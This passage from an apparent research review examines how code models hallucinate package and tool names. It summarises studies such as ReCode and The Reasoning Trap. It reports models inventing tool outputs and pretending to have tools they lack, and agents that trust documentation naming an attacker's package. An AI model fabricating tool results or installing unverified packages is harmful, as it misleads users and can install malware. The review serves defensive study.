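A model cannot learn the name of a package from training data collected before the package existed. This effect can be large, as in the repository tests by Spira and colleagues, where models rarely knew who owned a recent project.

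More frequent updates would narrow the gap. BOUND took less than two minutes per edit on its small models. Adaptive unlearning is proposed for use between releases, although training a leading model that way exceeded the researchers' computing budget. But whoever updates a model must decide which new packages to trust, and new packages with few users are the hardest to tell from squats.

Adding new facts by fine-tuning can also make models worse. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models on about 2,000 examples of changes to Python libraries. On a separate test of changed functions, one model's share of tasks solved rose from 67.3% to 69.4% and the other's fell from 59.1% to 53.4%. Both became worse at general programming. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) fine-tuned three models to describe what unfamiliar functions do, and all three did worse than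 before.

### Training a model to look things up

A model that looks up names does not need to have memorised them. ReCode's main method trains this skill by giving the model old code and a description of what has changed in the library, and having it rewrite the code for the new version. Reinforcement learning rewards the model according to how closely its code resembles the correct version, and penalises code that breaks the language's rules.

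The test used invented changes to 54 functions, so the answers could not have been in the models' earlier training data. The best version of the training method raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above that of a general-purpose reasoning model more than four times its size. Its score on an extended HumanEval test fell from 84.1% to 81.7%, compared with a fall to 70.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

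Training models to rely on documentation is probably more useful than training them to memorise names, because the skill still works when libraries change. Wu and colleagues always supplied correct documentation, but a model that learns to trust what it reads over what it remembers will presumably also trust a page that names an attacker's package. Agents already tend to follow bad documentation.

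The model also has to decide to look something up, which ReCode does not train because the documentation is already in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents may even discourage looking things up. If an agent practises in an environment without attackers, a wrong package name produces an error, the agent tries another, and it still gets the full reward when the program works. In real use, the first wrong guess may install malware. Developers could correct this by penalising any attempt to install a package that the agent had not first found in a trusted source. Nobody seems to have published a test of such training on package names.

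### Training a model to say it does not know

When no source has the answer, the safe response is to say so. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that some training makes models worse at this. They gave models tasks that required a particular tool, such as a function that looks up the time in a town, but did not supply the tool. A model failed if it acted as if it had the tool or invented the tool's output.

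Reinforcement learning that taught Qwen2.5-7B to reason and then use tools raised its score on ordinary tool tasks from 0.22 to 0.45, but also raised its failure rate from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the failure rate only to 41.4% and the score to 0.28. Training on mathematics problems alone, with no tools, also raised the failure rate.

The team then tried two remedies on the trained model. Instructing it not to use tools it had not been given lowered the failure rate only to 87.5%. The second remedy was preference training with DPO, using pairs in which the preferred answer was to call the tool correctly if it was available and to report it missing if it was not. This lowered the failure rate to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

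Two remedies tried on one small model are too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that reducing these inventions unavoidably makes a model less useful. Its results for the newer Qwen3 models look much better, with failure rates of 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 8.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version when reasoning was switched on. An invented tool is also a simpler case than an invented package, because the agent is given a complete list of its tools. A model that names packages from memory can decline at the right moment only if it can identify which of its memories are unreliable.
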